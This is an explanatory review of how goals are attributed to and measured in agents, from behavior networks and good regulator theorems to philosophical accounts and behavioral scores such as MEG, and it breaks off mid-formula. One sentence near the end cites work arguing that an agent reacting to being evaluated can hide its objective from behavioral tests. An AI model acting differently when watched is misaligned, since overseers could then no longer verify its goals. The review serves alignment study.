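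The goal is therefore easy to locate and replace, as it was in Shakey. But no planner works out a sequence of actions, and the modules receive only amounts of activation, not a description of the goal. Increasing G relative to F makes the agent stick more closely to its goals, while decreasing it makes the agent respond more to opportunities. This simplicity limits what the networks can do. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* points out that modules can't pass variables to each other, so a network presumably needs a separate module for picking up each object. *DiPRA* (2009) says the networks can handle competing goals but are unsuited to open-ended domains.

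### How the networks compared with other designs

In his 1993 thesis, Toby Tyrrell compared Maes's network with four other methods for choosing actions. Each controlled a simulated animal that had to find food and water, avoid predators and other dangers, groom, sleep in its den and mate. A method's score was the number of times its animal mated in its life. Tyrrell's own method, the Extended Rosenblatt and Payton architecture (ERP), did best. Its parts all run at once and pass preferences down through a hierarchy. It decides only when the preferences reach individual actions, so it can pick a compromise that serves several needs.

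In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson later used the same simulation to test Edmund, which follows a prioritized list of behaviors and ignores much of what the animal could attend to. The first version only pursued mates. On average, it lived less than half a day but mated slightly more than twice, which beat Tyrrell's best version of Maes's network. Bryson attributes part of that network's poor result to its failure to favor actions that satisfy a need, such as eating, over preparatory actions.

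The table gives the average number of matings for the finished Edmund and ERP in Tyrrell's standard world and three variants.

| World | Edmund | ERP | Edmund, scarce food | ERP, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1 | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2 | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Variant 3 | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With the original food supply, Edmund's overall advantage across the four worlds was not statistically significant. It was clearer when food was scarce, although ERP still won in the third variant. Edmund was also much simpler, with 26 thresholds to ERP's 264 weights. Bryson concludes that an agent may do better by ignoring some information, because this makes a good design easier to find.

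Maes's design, built around explicit goals, did worst of these three. Neither of the others stored the goal researchers scored them on, "mate as often as possible." Explicit goals therefore did not ensure success in this simulation, and how a design settled conflicts between needs seems to have mattered more. The evidence is limited because Tyrrell wrote the version of Maes's network that lost, and Bryson tuned Edmund over thousands of runs.

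### What the good regulator theorems prove

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that success requires an internal model of the world. In their theorem, a regulator responds to a system's state, and the state and response together produce an outcome. The regulator is successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and simple if it contains no unnecessary randomness.

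The theorem shows that a regulator that is both successful and simple always gives the same response to the same state of the system. Conant and Ashby count this mapping from states to responses as a model. But the response could be the same in every state, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. If one setting of a heater kept a room at the same temperature in all weather, a heater stuck at that setting would count as a model of the weather.

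According to John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the original proof shows that any regulator it covers is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the system's state and then chooses its response. The regulator doesn't have to do this reconstruction internally. Wentworth proves a stronger result for a regulator that must store what it has learned before it finds out which of many tasks it faces. Such a regulator has to build a model if it stores no more than it needs.

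*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "good set" G, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. For a thermostat, G might be all the combinations in which the room is between 19 and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

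An observer can then attribute beliefs and wants to the agent. When the agent is in state x:

- it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x
- it "wants" the environment to be in one of the states that G pairs with x

Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when these beliefs change consistently with what it senses and always imply that its wants are satisfied. In this sense, every good regulator has a model. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and so always has the same belief, that things are somewhere in R. They call this model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective whose beliefs change with each clue.

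The observer chooses the goal G in this theorem. G might be a designer's specification or a biologist's guess about an animal's evolutionary history, and another observer could choose a different goal. In the proof, the agent "wants" G by definition, so the proof cannot show that the agent encodes a goal.

### Recovering a world model by asking for bets

Richens and colleagues prove a more substantial result, which they present as an answer to Brooks's view that an agent can do without a model of the world. Their agent chooses actions based on a goal and the history so far. It fully observes an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another. A goal's depth is the number of steps it has. The agent must be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

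From such an agent's choices alone, one can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given result. The estimate's error is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.3, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07.

The method resembles asking the agent to bet. Suppose a push opens a stiff door 30 percent of the time. The experimenter lets the agent choose whether to aim for the door to open at most r times or more than r times in its next ten pushes, and the agent's first move shows which goal it chose. When r is 0, 1 or 2, an ideal agent picks "more than r." At r = 3 it switches, because three openings or fewer is the more likely result. The experimenter can infer from the switch that the probability is around 3 in 10, and using more pushes gives a more precise estimate.

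Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. They also prove that the method cannot recover the probabilities if an agent is good only at goals it can achieve in a single step. Cifuentes extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe, and shows that a much smaller range of goals is enough.

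The theorem shows that the policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, since any policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

### Why a world model is not yet a goal

Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older methods. Each takes two of three things as given and works out the missing one.

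| Method | Given | Works out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | World model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | World model and policy | Goal |
| Richens and colleagues | Policy and goal | World model |

In their theorem, the goal is an input. Whoever runs the procedure gives the agent each goal and watches what it does, so the information required for the calculation with k goals always comes from outside the agent. The theorem assumes that the agent can take in a goal and act on it, and proves that such an agent must also have learned how its environment works.

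The recovered model isn't specific to any goal either. If someone took two copies of such an agent and permanently set one to carry cups and the other to smash them, the world model recovered beforehand would be the same for both. Braitenberg's vehicle and Herbert don't meet the theorem's conditions, because nobody can test them on a wide range of other goals. The theorem therefore leaves open whether an agent with a single job needs a world model, and it doesn't address whether such an agent needs a stored goal.

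Keijzer describes a small robot, built by Christopher Longuet-Higgins, that has a world model but no stored goal. It drives around on a table but has no sensor for the edge. Its main wheels turn two small wheels, which move a piece of sandpaper underneath the robot. The sandpaper has the same shape as the table, and the small wheels' position on it always matches the robot's position on the table. When a small wheel meets the ridge at the sandpaper's edge, it closes a circuit that rings a bell to call someone to rescue the robot. The sandpaper represents where the table ends, but nothing on it marks the edge as a place to avoid. If someone connected the circuit to a motor that drove the robot forward, the same model would help it drive off the table.

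## If no part encodes the goal, what makes it the agent's goal?

Nothing in Longuet-Higgins's robot marks the edge of the table as a place to avoid, yet it seems natural to say that the robot is trying not to fall off. If that is true, something other than a stored goal must make it true. Philosophers have proposed four candidates: the predictions we can make by attributing the goal, the mechanism's history, the way a living system maintains itself, and the surroundings that guide the agent.

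To compare them, we can imagine a robot that works like Herbert, but reliably. Someone leaves a candle the size and shape of a soda can on a desk, and the robot takes the candle home. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the robot's goal was.

### Goals as compact predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can predict many systems by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and goals, which he called taking the intentional stance. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Dennett saw no sharp line between really having a goal and behaving as if one had it; for him, the test is whether the stance is useful. In a 1991 paper, "Real Patterns," Dennett added that a pattern is real if it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing them. The three words "It collects cans" cover thousands of runs that would otherwise require simulating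 every module. Researchers have since built numerical measures on this idea.

The approach applies equally to people, animals and machines, but it can be misleading about how a system works. Okasha describes Portia spiders, which take detours around obstacles to reach their prey, even if they lose sight of it on the way. Experiments showed that the spiders follow a simple rule based on the horizontal lines they can see, although they seem to study the terrain and plan a route. Dennett could reply that attributing a goal was still a good way to form a testable hypothesis.

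Scott Alexander (2011), in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, describes a machine for which the attribution itself breaks down. The robot moves forward, sweeps its camera around and fires a laser at any area whose blue value is above a threshold. Anyone watching would conclude that its goal is to destroy blue objects. Alexander then imagines two changes:

- A gray projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The way to get rid of the blue is to shoot the projector, but the robot ignores it and keeps shooting the hologram.
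- Someone covers the camera with a lens that inverts colors, so that yellow objects look blue. The robot neither resists the lens nor corrects for it, and starts shooting yellow objects.

Until then, "it destroys blue objects" and "it shoots at whatever registers as blue" had fit the robot's behavior equally well. Only the second still does. Alexander says that adding exceptions to the goal for holograms and lenses would be like overfitting a curve. He concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor" and that destroying blue things was a goal of the people who built it.

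This conclusion fits Alexander's robot better than Braitenberg's vehicle. The robot never checks whether a shot worked, whereas the vehicle turns again when someone moves the lamp. A stored goal wouldn't necessarily make it clear what the robot wants, either. In a comment on Alexander's post, Wei Dai imagined a robot that behaves identically but chooses its actions according to a goal. It models the world as a flat grid of colored cells and gives blue cells a negative value. Since the world isn't such a grid, it's still unclear what this robot wants. Another commenter pointed out that it could reduce the blue in its grid by changing its camera.

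Rohin Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, tests whether an agent has a goal by changing its circumstances. He compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and searches for the move that leads to the best result against a perfect opponent. The other looks up each position in a large table of moves. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the table program now loses to almost anyone. Shah concludes that attributing a goal to an agent means predicting what it will do in new situations. The can robot passes this test when someone rearranges the desks and arguably fails it with the candle, so attributing a goal to it is reliable only in some situations.

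Unless something limits what counts as a goal, every agent has one. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, shows this with a utility function, which assigns numbers to what an agent might do or bring about. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action:

```
U(h, a) = 1   if the agent's policy would choose a after h
U(h, a) = 0   otherwise
```

Over ten steps, an agent gets the maximum score of 10 by doing exactly what it would have done anyway. By this standard, a robot that only twitches is a perfect maximizer, and so is the can robot. The can robot scores as much for picking up the candle as for picking up a can, so it can never make a mistake.

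Shah criticized the inference that a highly intelligent agent must be goal-directed because its choices are consistent enough to fit a utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with him about what follows from consistency. Another reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts his argument as technically sound but says it overlooks an important connection between consistency and goals. Even so, fitting some utility function does not by itself show that an agent has a goal.

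Dennett's demand for compactness rules out Shah's function, because the function contains the agent's whole policy and so is no shorter than the policy itself. In the candle incident, the same demand favors "it wants can-shaped things" over "it wants cans and believes the candle is one." Both descriptions predict the same movements, but the first is simpler. The robot can't discover that it was wrong, so the extra belief in the second adds nothing to the prediction.

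Simplicity cannot always determine which goal an agent has. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong argue that observers cannot infer an agent's preferences from its behavior without knowing how rational it is. An agent that wants cans and always chooses the best action moves exactly like one that hates cans and always chooses the worst. Someone taking the intentional stance can rule out the second possibility only by assuming that the agent is roughly rational.

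### Goals from history

Ruth Millikan and other philosophers look to the past instead. On a selected-effect account, what a trait is for depends on the effects that led natural selection to preserve it. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. For artifacts, designers' choices can take the place of natural selection. If the engineers kept the can finder because it led earlier versions of the robot to soda cans, then it is for finding soda cans, and its response to the candle was a mistake.

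The account explains how something can have a purpose it fails to fulfill. The purpose of a heart that has stopped is still to pump blood, and the purpose of a robot whose scanner broke on its first day would still be to collect cans, although nobody could use that purpose to predict the robot's behavior.

But the effect that natural selection favored may differ from the end that the behavior tracks. Freshwater plankton move up and down each day. The philosopher Larry Wright pointed out in 1973 that, according to experiments with artificial light, this movement keeps the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely protection from predators. Similarly, the reflexes of Connell's snail take it to dark cracks, but natural selection presumably favored those reflexes because algae grow there.

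A mechanism also has a chain of effects. The robot removes cans, which clears the desks, which pleases the people who work there, and any of these effects could explain why the engineers kept the design. Herbert's case is even less clear because Connell built the robot for a doctoral thesis, so one could say its purpose was to demonstrate an architecture. Okasha answers that calling one effect "the" function is partly a matter of convention. If a later effect was beneficial, the earlier effects that produced it were beneficial too. This is reasonable, but it means that a mechanism's history is compatible with several goals.

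Copies also pose a problem. If an accident produced an exact duplicate of the robot, the duplicate would collect cans just as well, but it would have no history and therefore no purpose. Millikan accepted the parallel conclusion that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs or intentions. Her position is consistent, but saying that the duplicate collects cans would still help someone predict what it would do next.

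### Goals that matter to the system itself

Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain goals by how a system works now. A living body has to keep rebuilding itself, and its parts depend on one another to do so. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body need it to. The paper extends this to behavior. Habits strengthen with use and come to depend on other habits. An agent's most general goal is to keep this web of habits going.

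More specific goals are constraints on how the habits combine, and nothing needs to encode them. Barandiaran and Rama compare behavior to a ball rolling on an elastic sheet. The slopes guide the ball from many starting places toward a low point, called an attractor, while the ball's weight changes the slopes. They locate agency in how the whole system shapes the sheet, and warn against identifying the agent with the ball.

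An attractor alone isn't a goal, because then wherever a system ended up would be its goal. It could never fail, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be to die. Barandiaran and Rama therefore add three requirements:

- The behavior starts in relation to the goal.
- The agent can compensate for disturbances or switch to another method.
- The ending makes a difference. Success leads on to something else, while failure leads the agent to try again, change its method or give up in a way that affects what it does next.

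Barandiaran and Rama illustrate the account with an error that infants make between about 8 and 12 months of age. An adult hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches, but a few seconds later the infant searches in A again. In their explanation, the habit of going to A conflicts with the recent memory of the toy at B, and the error is a failure to coordinate the two. Infants do significantly better at B if they search standing up instead of sitting. Failure also matters to the infants, who look at other people more just after searching in the wrong place.

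The can robot meets the second requirement when it drives around a chair, but bringing home a candle has no consequences for it. Barandiaran and Rama write that a robot that stops after finishing a task may remain indifferent to its success. They accept that artifacts can be directed toward goals that designers or users assign, but deny that these goals are the artifacts' own.

One might object that agents often pursue goals that do nothing to maintain them. Barandiaran and Rama discuss a bird that migrates to a breeding ground where it can no longer survive, and a musician who trains for a concert hall that no longer exists. They argue that the attractor still shapes the behavior in both cases. Their account concerns the maintenance of a web of habits as well as a body. A robot's learned habits might come to depend on one another similarly, which makes it harder to exclude every machine.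 Herbert could not develop such habits because its modules never changed.

### Guidance from outside

In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) propose that a larger physical structure, which they call a field, surrounds and guides a goal-directed entity. They think it was a mistake to look for this guidance inside the agent, and they trace the mistake to Aristotle. A homing torpedo, for example, travels within the sound that spreads from its target. A current may push it off course, but it recovers as long as it can still detect the sound. Its electronics are necessary, but they contain no information about where the target is. Similarly, young sunflowers follow the sun from east to west during the day, but stop turning in a greenhouse where the light stays in one place.

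Herbert fits this account well. Light reflected from the can guided the robot to the desk, and it found its way home partly with a compass, which relies on the same magnetic field that guides some sea turtles back to the beach where they hatched.

Genes and intentions are harder to reconcile with the claim that guidance is always external, because both seem to guide from within. Babcock and McShea reply that genes are confined to single cells and contain no map of the body, and that the guidance comes from larger structures, such as chemical gradients across an embryo. They suggest that intentions surround conscious thought. A person who wants bread may start thinking about car keys and traffic, but the intention keeps bringing their thoughts back to bread. Babcock and McShea concede that scientists know little about the physical structure of intentions. If they are right, a guiding field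 can be inside the agent as long as it is outside the process it guides, which makes their claim less surprising than it first sounds.

Robots pose a more serious problem. Two of Braitenberg's vehicles, one with crossed wires and one with uncrossed, can sit in the same light and drive in opposite directions. Babcock and McShea consider an organism whose genetic switch makes it move toward light at one stage of life and away from it at another. They argue that it contains two goal-directed systems: light guides the movement, and a larger structure in the body probably guides the switch. The vehicle's wires, however, stay as its builder left them. The light determines where the vehicle will find the lamp, but the wiring determines whether it approaches. To explain the wiring, Babcock and McShea could appeal to the builder's intentions, just as they say a hammer has a function only as part of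 a system that includes its user.

*Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, a later paper by Babcock and McShea, presents fields as an addition to mechanistic explanations. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) likewise calls some of a dung beetle's internal mechanisms "undeniably necessary" for moving away from a dung pile. This version is easier to accept, and it allows that part of the goal may be inside the agent.

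### The candle on four accounts

None of these philosophers discusses the candle, so the table applies their accounts to it.

| Account | What the robot's goal is | Where the goal is | Was taking the candle an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | The end that predicts its behavior most compactly, probably collecting can-shaped objects | In a pattern in its behavior | Probably not, but ignoring a can in plain view would be |
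| Selected effects | Collecting soda cans | In the history of its design | Yes, because the can finder failed to do what the engineers kept it for |
| Organizational | None of its own | In the people who assign it a task | Only for those people |
| Externalist | The end toward which its surroundings guide it | In the reflected light and, on a larger scale, in the engineers' intentions | Not relative to the light, but yes relative to the intentions |

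The accounts are useful for different purposes, so they conflict less than the table suggests. Someone predicting whether the robot will take a pepper mill of the same shape needs the first account. Someone deciding whether the robot needs repair has to know what it was meant to do, which they cannot learn from its behavior alone. The organizational account is mainly relevant to whether anything matters to the robot itself.

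### Fact, bias or useful shorthand

Okasha asks whether people who attribute goals in biology are stating facts, projecting human purposes onto nature or using a helpful shorthand. He doubts that goal-directed processes form a natural kind, a category whose members have something important in common. An embryo's development and a salmon's journey home both reach an endpoint despite disturbances, but we can't learn how one works by studying the other. Psychologists have also found that, from an early age, people tend to see purposes where there are none.

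Okasha thinks attempts to define goal-directedness by behavior alone have failed. A marble comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl from any starting point, yet hardly anyone would say the bottom is its goal. A salmon may head for a stream that has dried up, so the goal need not be a place the behavior can reach. He thinks the most promising candidate for what goal-directed processes have in common is an inner representation that helps cause the behavior. By that standard, the can robot would not be goal-directed.

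"The robot collects cans" can still be true, and not merely a projection. Chairs don't form a natural kind either, but it is a fact that some rooms contain them. Okasha's argument better supports a narrower conclusion, that knowing an agent's goal doesn't reveal what sort of mechanism produces it.

Okasha is more favorable to biologists who describe an organism as an agent pursuing survival and reproduction. He argues that this shorthand reflects something real as long as the organism has unity of purpose, meaning its traits contribute to the same overall end. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke lacks this unity. It forages normally, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The fluke must enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist who treated the ant as a single agent would not understand its behavior.

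A similar condition seems reasonable for modular robots. Herbert's wandering, reaching and grasping all helped bring cans home, so it makes sense to attribute that goal to the whole robot. If someone added a module that drove Herbert into the elevator every evening, each module would still have a job, but they would no longer share an end that one could call the robot's goal.

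## Can goal-directedness be measured from behavior alone?

According to the intentional stance, attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps predict what the system does. Several researchers have proposed ways to measure how much it helps, using only a record of the system's choices.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for a trajectory, the record of what a system sensed and did. A device hypothesis connects what the system senses directly to its actions, as in "when there is a wall in front, turn right." An agent hypothesis names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. If both kinds start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

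P(agent | h) = A(h) / (A(h) + D(h))

Here h is the trajectory. A(h) is the probability of the system's actions, averaged over a list of agent hypotheses, and D(h) is the same average over a list of device hypotheses.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device could react only to its last move and the cell in front of it, which still allows about 10^14 rules. An agent could have any of the four balloons as its goal. The table gives the surprise of each trajectory, −ln A(h) or −ln D(h), and the explanation with the lower number is better.

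| Trajectory | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Toward the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight run to the magenta balloon makes "agent" about 940 times as probable as "device." In the fifth row, the agent explanation is more probable only because Orseau and colleagues let agents change goals with a small penalty. If agents can't change goals, the agent explanation's surprise is 92.1, and the device explanation is more probable.

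These verdicts depend on what the lists include. "Stay away from walls" was not one of the four goals, so no agent hypothesis was likely to explain the second trajectory. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. They place the thermostat on the borderline because its rule and its goal take about equally long to describe. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in the board game Go, is clearly on the agent side even when it doesn't search ahead, since "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. Braitenberg's vehicle presumably belongs near the thermostat, and a reliable Herbert nearer to AlphaGo.

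### A score for the light-seeking vehicle

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare a goal with random guessing instead of with a rival mechanism. Their measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It starts from a candidate utility function and predicts that the agent will choose option d in situation s with this probability:

p_β(d | s) = exp(β × u(d, s)) / (sum of exp(β × u(d', s)) over all options d')

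In this formula, u(d, s) is the average utility that results from choosing d in s, and β is how reliably the agent picks better options. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random. As β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best option. A policy of this form is called soft-optimal. Of all the policies that achieve a given average utility, it is the most random one, so it assumes as little as possible about the agent beyond the goal. For one choice among n options, the score is:

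MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln p_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

The average is over the situations the agent meets and the choices it actually makes.

Suppose that a light-seeking vehicle keeps coming to forks with a lamp on one side, and turns toward the lamp 90 percent of the time. Let the utility be 1 for turning toward the lamp and −1 for turning away. The best prediction gives "toward" a probability of 0.9, which requires β = ln 3, or about 1.10. The score is then:

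```
MEG = 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln(1/2)
    = −0.325 + 0.693
    = 0.37 nats (approximately)
```

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The calculation is equivalent to ln 2 minus the entropy of (0.9, 0.1). A larger β that predicted "toward" 99 percent of the time would score only 0.22, because it would give the wrong turns a probability of just 1 percent.

A vehicle that turned at random would score 0, and one that always turned toward the lamp would score 0.69. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse that heads for cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19. They interpret the score as the amount of evidence that an agent is pursuing the goal rather than choosing at random. Over ten forks, the vehicle would score about 3.7 nats, so a typical record of its turns would be about 40 times as probable if it sought light as if it turned at random.

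A vehicle that turned *away* from the lamp 90 percent of the time would also score 0.37, with β = −ln 3. MEG measures how closely choices are tied to an outcome, whether they promote it or prevent it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign to the scores of agents that do worse than chance.

They also tested MEG on a grid in which an agent must reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. The score fell as the agent made more random moves. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still moved optimally, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. The score stayed high for the larger target when they let a program search for the utility function that best explained the moves. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal fit its behavior better than the goal of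 reaching any target square.

### A planner with the same choices

Suppose a planner like STRIPS, with the goal formula "at the lamp" and a faulty camera, also turns the right way at 90 percent of the forks. Its score is 0.37 too, because MEG depends on the options, their utilities and how often the agent chooses each one, not on how it makes the choice.

Measuring goal-directedness from behavior alone is useful for attributing goals, because it lets researchers compare a vehicle, a planner and a rat on one scale without ruling out implicit goals by definition. It is inadequate for correcting goals, because the planner needs a new formula and the vehicle needs new wiring, and a score of 0.37 doesn't show which repair to try.

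The two machines might still behave differently in other conditions, as Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs did. If someone put a pane of glass in front of the lamp, with a gap at one side, the vehicle would presumably push against the glass while the planner drove around it. The planner would then score well on the goal "reach the lamp," and the vehicle would not. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG covers only the situations in which the agent was observed. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different first move takes them into different parts of the world. So part of the apparent defect comes from a lack of varied tests, and wider testing would remove it. But if two machines behave alike in every condition anyone tries, only someone who looks inside them would find a difference.

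### Any fixed behavior is best for something

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask which beliefs and goals an observer could consistently attribute to a system, given full knowledge of how it would respond to any series of inputs. Their framework has four elements:

- S is the set of things the system can sense, and A is the set of actions it can take.
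- π is its policy, which gives the probability of each next action after everything that has happened so far.
- ε is an imagined world that takes in actions and returns things to sense, together with a signal for success or no success that the system cannot observe.

The observer may attribute ε to the system if no policy has a better chance than π of succeeding at least once in ε. The imagined world stands for both what the system believes about its surroundings and the goal it is trying to achieve in them. It need not resemble the real world.

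McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the *only* optimal policy for some ε. Their proof uses a world in which any departure from the policy makes success impossible. We could therefore interpret a vehicle that always turned toward the light as believing that a single wrong turn would make success impossible. The policy of the vehicle that errs 10 percent of the time is not the only optimal one for any ε, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do just as well. But it is still optimal for some ε, such as a world in which the vehicle succeeds whatever it does. McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognize agents by some special feature of their behavior.

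Shah's utility function creates a similar problem for MEG, because it would give any deterministic policy the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore exclude the agent's own actions and define goals only over other variables, such as places on a map. This removes the trivial goals but still leaves more than one. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even unlimited data on an expert's behavior cannot fully determine the expert's rewards. For example, adding a bonus for entering a room and a matching penalty for leaving it would not change the expert's behavior.

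Attributions do have to stay consistent over time, which leads to an odd result. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once. Its first step succeeds nine times out of ten and takes it to room X; otherwise it fails and ends up in room Y. The agent can't tell the rooms apart. Success on the next step requires action 1 in X and action 2 in Y. The agent should take action 2, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. An observer can then say that the agent "believes" it is in Y, although Y is improbable. McGregor and colleagues show that a permitted attribution stays permitted if the observer updates it as though success had not yet occurred.

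Their framework doesn't rank the attributions it permits, and they call such a ranking a crucial missing part. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, apply a stricter test. They check whether the system's internal dynamics fit a rational agent with beliefs and goals, which requires knowing more than its behavior.

### No cheese, a stone, a black hole and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard support their doubts about such scores by taking the mouse from MacDermott and colleagues and changing the scene:

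- The grid contains no cheese. No route is better than another, so wandering at random looks the same as searching for cheese.
- A stone replaces the mouse. It cannot move, so its best behavior and its random behavior are the same.
- A black hole replaces the cheese. Every route ends in it, so again no behavior is better than any other.
- Two mice look for the same cheese, and the best move for each depends on what the other does.

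MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero toward anything it cannot affect, which seems to answer the first two cases. In the third, all options have the same utility, so the soft-optimal policy is random for every β and the score is again zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in the grid without cheese, which makes every behavior there equally goal-directed. They add that the black hole case depends on how one sets up the model, such as whether different routes count as different outcomes.

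The zeros are less troubling if the score measures the amount of evidence. A grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse likes cheese, but testing the mouse in a grid with cheese can.

MEG is harder to calculate for the two mice because it assumes a causal diagram without loops, and each mouse's decision depends on the other's. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, for example, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can break the loop, but only by assuming that the mice cooperate or that they compete, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. One could instead treat the second mouse's actual habits as part of the first one's surroundings and calculate MEG as before. The score would then hold only while the second mouse kept those habits, which is a serious limitation for agents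 that adapt to each other.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object that goals have no natural level of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and one can always add another condition that fits its behavior so far. An experimenter can distinguish any two of these goals with the right test, but not all of them at once. They conclude that a score describes how well a system fits a particular model of it. They would rather researchers observe behavior in realistic simulations than try to detect goals.

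Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) agree in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the observer's choices matter, but conclude that a science of agency has to work with them. They argue that any measurement of agency needs a reference frame, which specifies where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, which variables count as causes, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behavior count as adapting. Without a frame, even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees would count as having the goal of 20 degrees.

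This conclusion seems better because two observers who take the lamp as the target, count two options per fork and use the same record of turns will both calculate 0.37. Once an observer has chosen a frame, the record determines the score. Scores are therefore useful for comparing agents within one frame, but they mean very little if the frame isn't stated.

### When the goal is known and the behavior is still uncertain

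*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on how well an observer can predict what an agent will do outside its training environment, even if the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximize. The agent has learned exactly what each action does in its training environment, and it picks the action that is best according to its internal model of the world. The observer can watch the agent's actions and their results in training.

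In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Some of its patients then start taking a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a level only 40 percent of patients had before. Two internal models, A and B, fit the training data equally well. The table gives the recovery rates their equations imply.

| Situation | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
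| In training, under both models | 40% | 60% | Treatment 1 |
| With the second drug, under model A | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| With the second drug, under model B | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The predictions differ because the models differ on how the other 60 percent of patients would respond at the new blood pressure, which nobody has observed. No record of the AI's behavior in training can show which model it has learned.

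Bellot and colleagues also show when a prediction *is* possible. With two treatments and results that are either good or bad, the observer can be sure that the AI will prefer treatment 1 under the new condition z exactly when:

P1(z, good) + P0(z, bad) > 1

P1(z, good) is the probability in training that a patient who gets treatment 1 both meets condition z and has a good result. P0(z, bad) is the corresponding probability of a bad result with treatment 0. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is too low. If most patients had already had the new blood pressure, the sum might have been 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, which would be enough.

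If the AI learns only that something has changed, but not how, an observer cannot rule out any decision. The observer also cannot tell from behavior whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a patient from another group would have fared equally well, but can narrow down what the AI believes about the harm it causes. Watching the AI in several environments improves the observer's predictions. Not knowing its exact goal makes them worse, but they can still be informative if the real goal and the measured one were closely linked in training.

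These theorems are about agents with a world model, so they don't apply directly to the vehicle or to Connell's snail. They also assume that being tested doesn't change how the agent behaves. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when an agent can react to being evaluated, a finite amount of behavior may not be enough to identify its objective.

### Separating effort from ability

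A vehicle that turns the wrong way 10 percent of the time may have poor sensors, or it may not use good ones fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a measure that separates the two:

GD = (R − R0) / (R* − R0)

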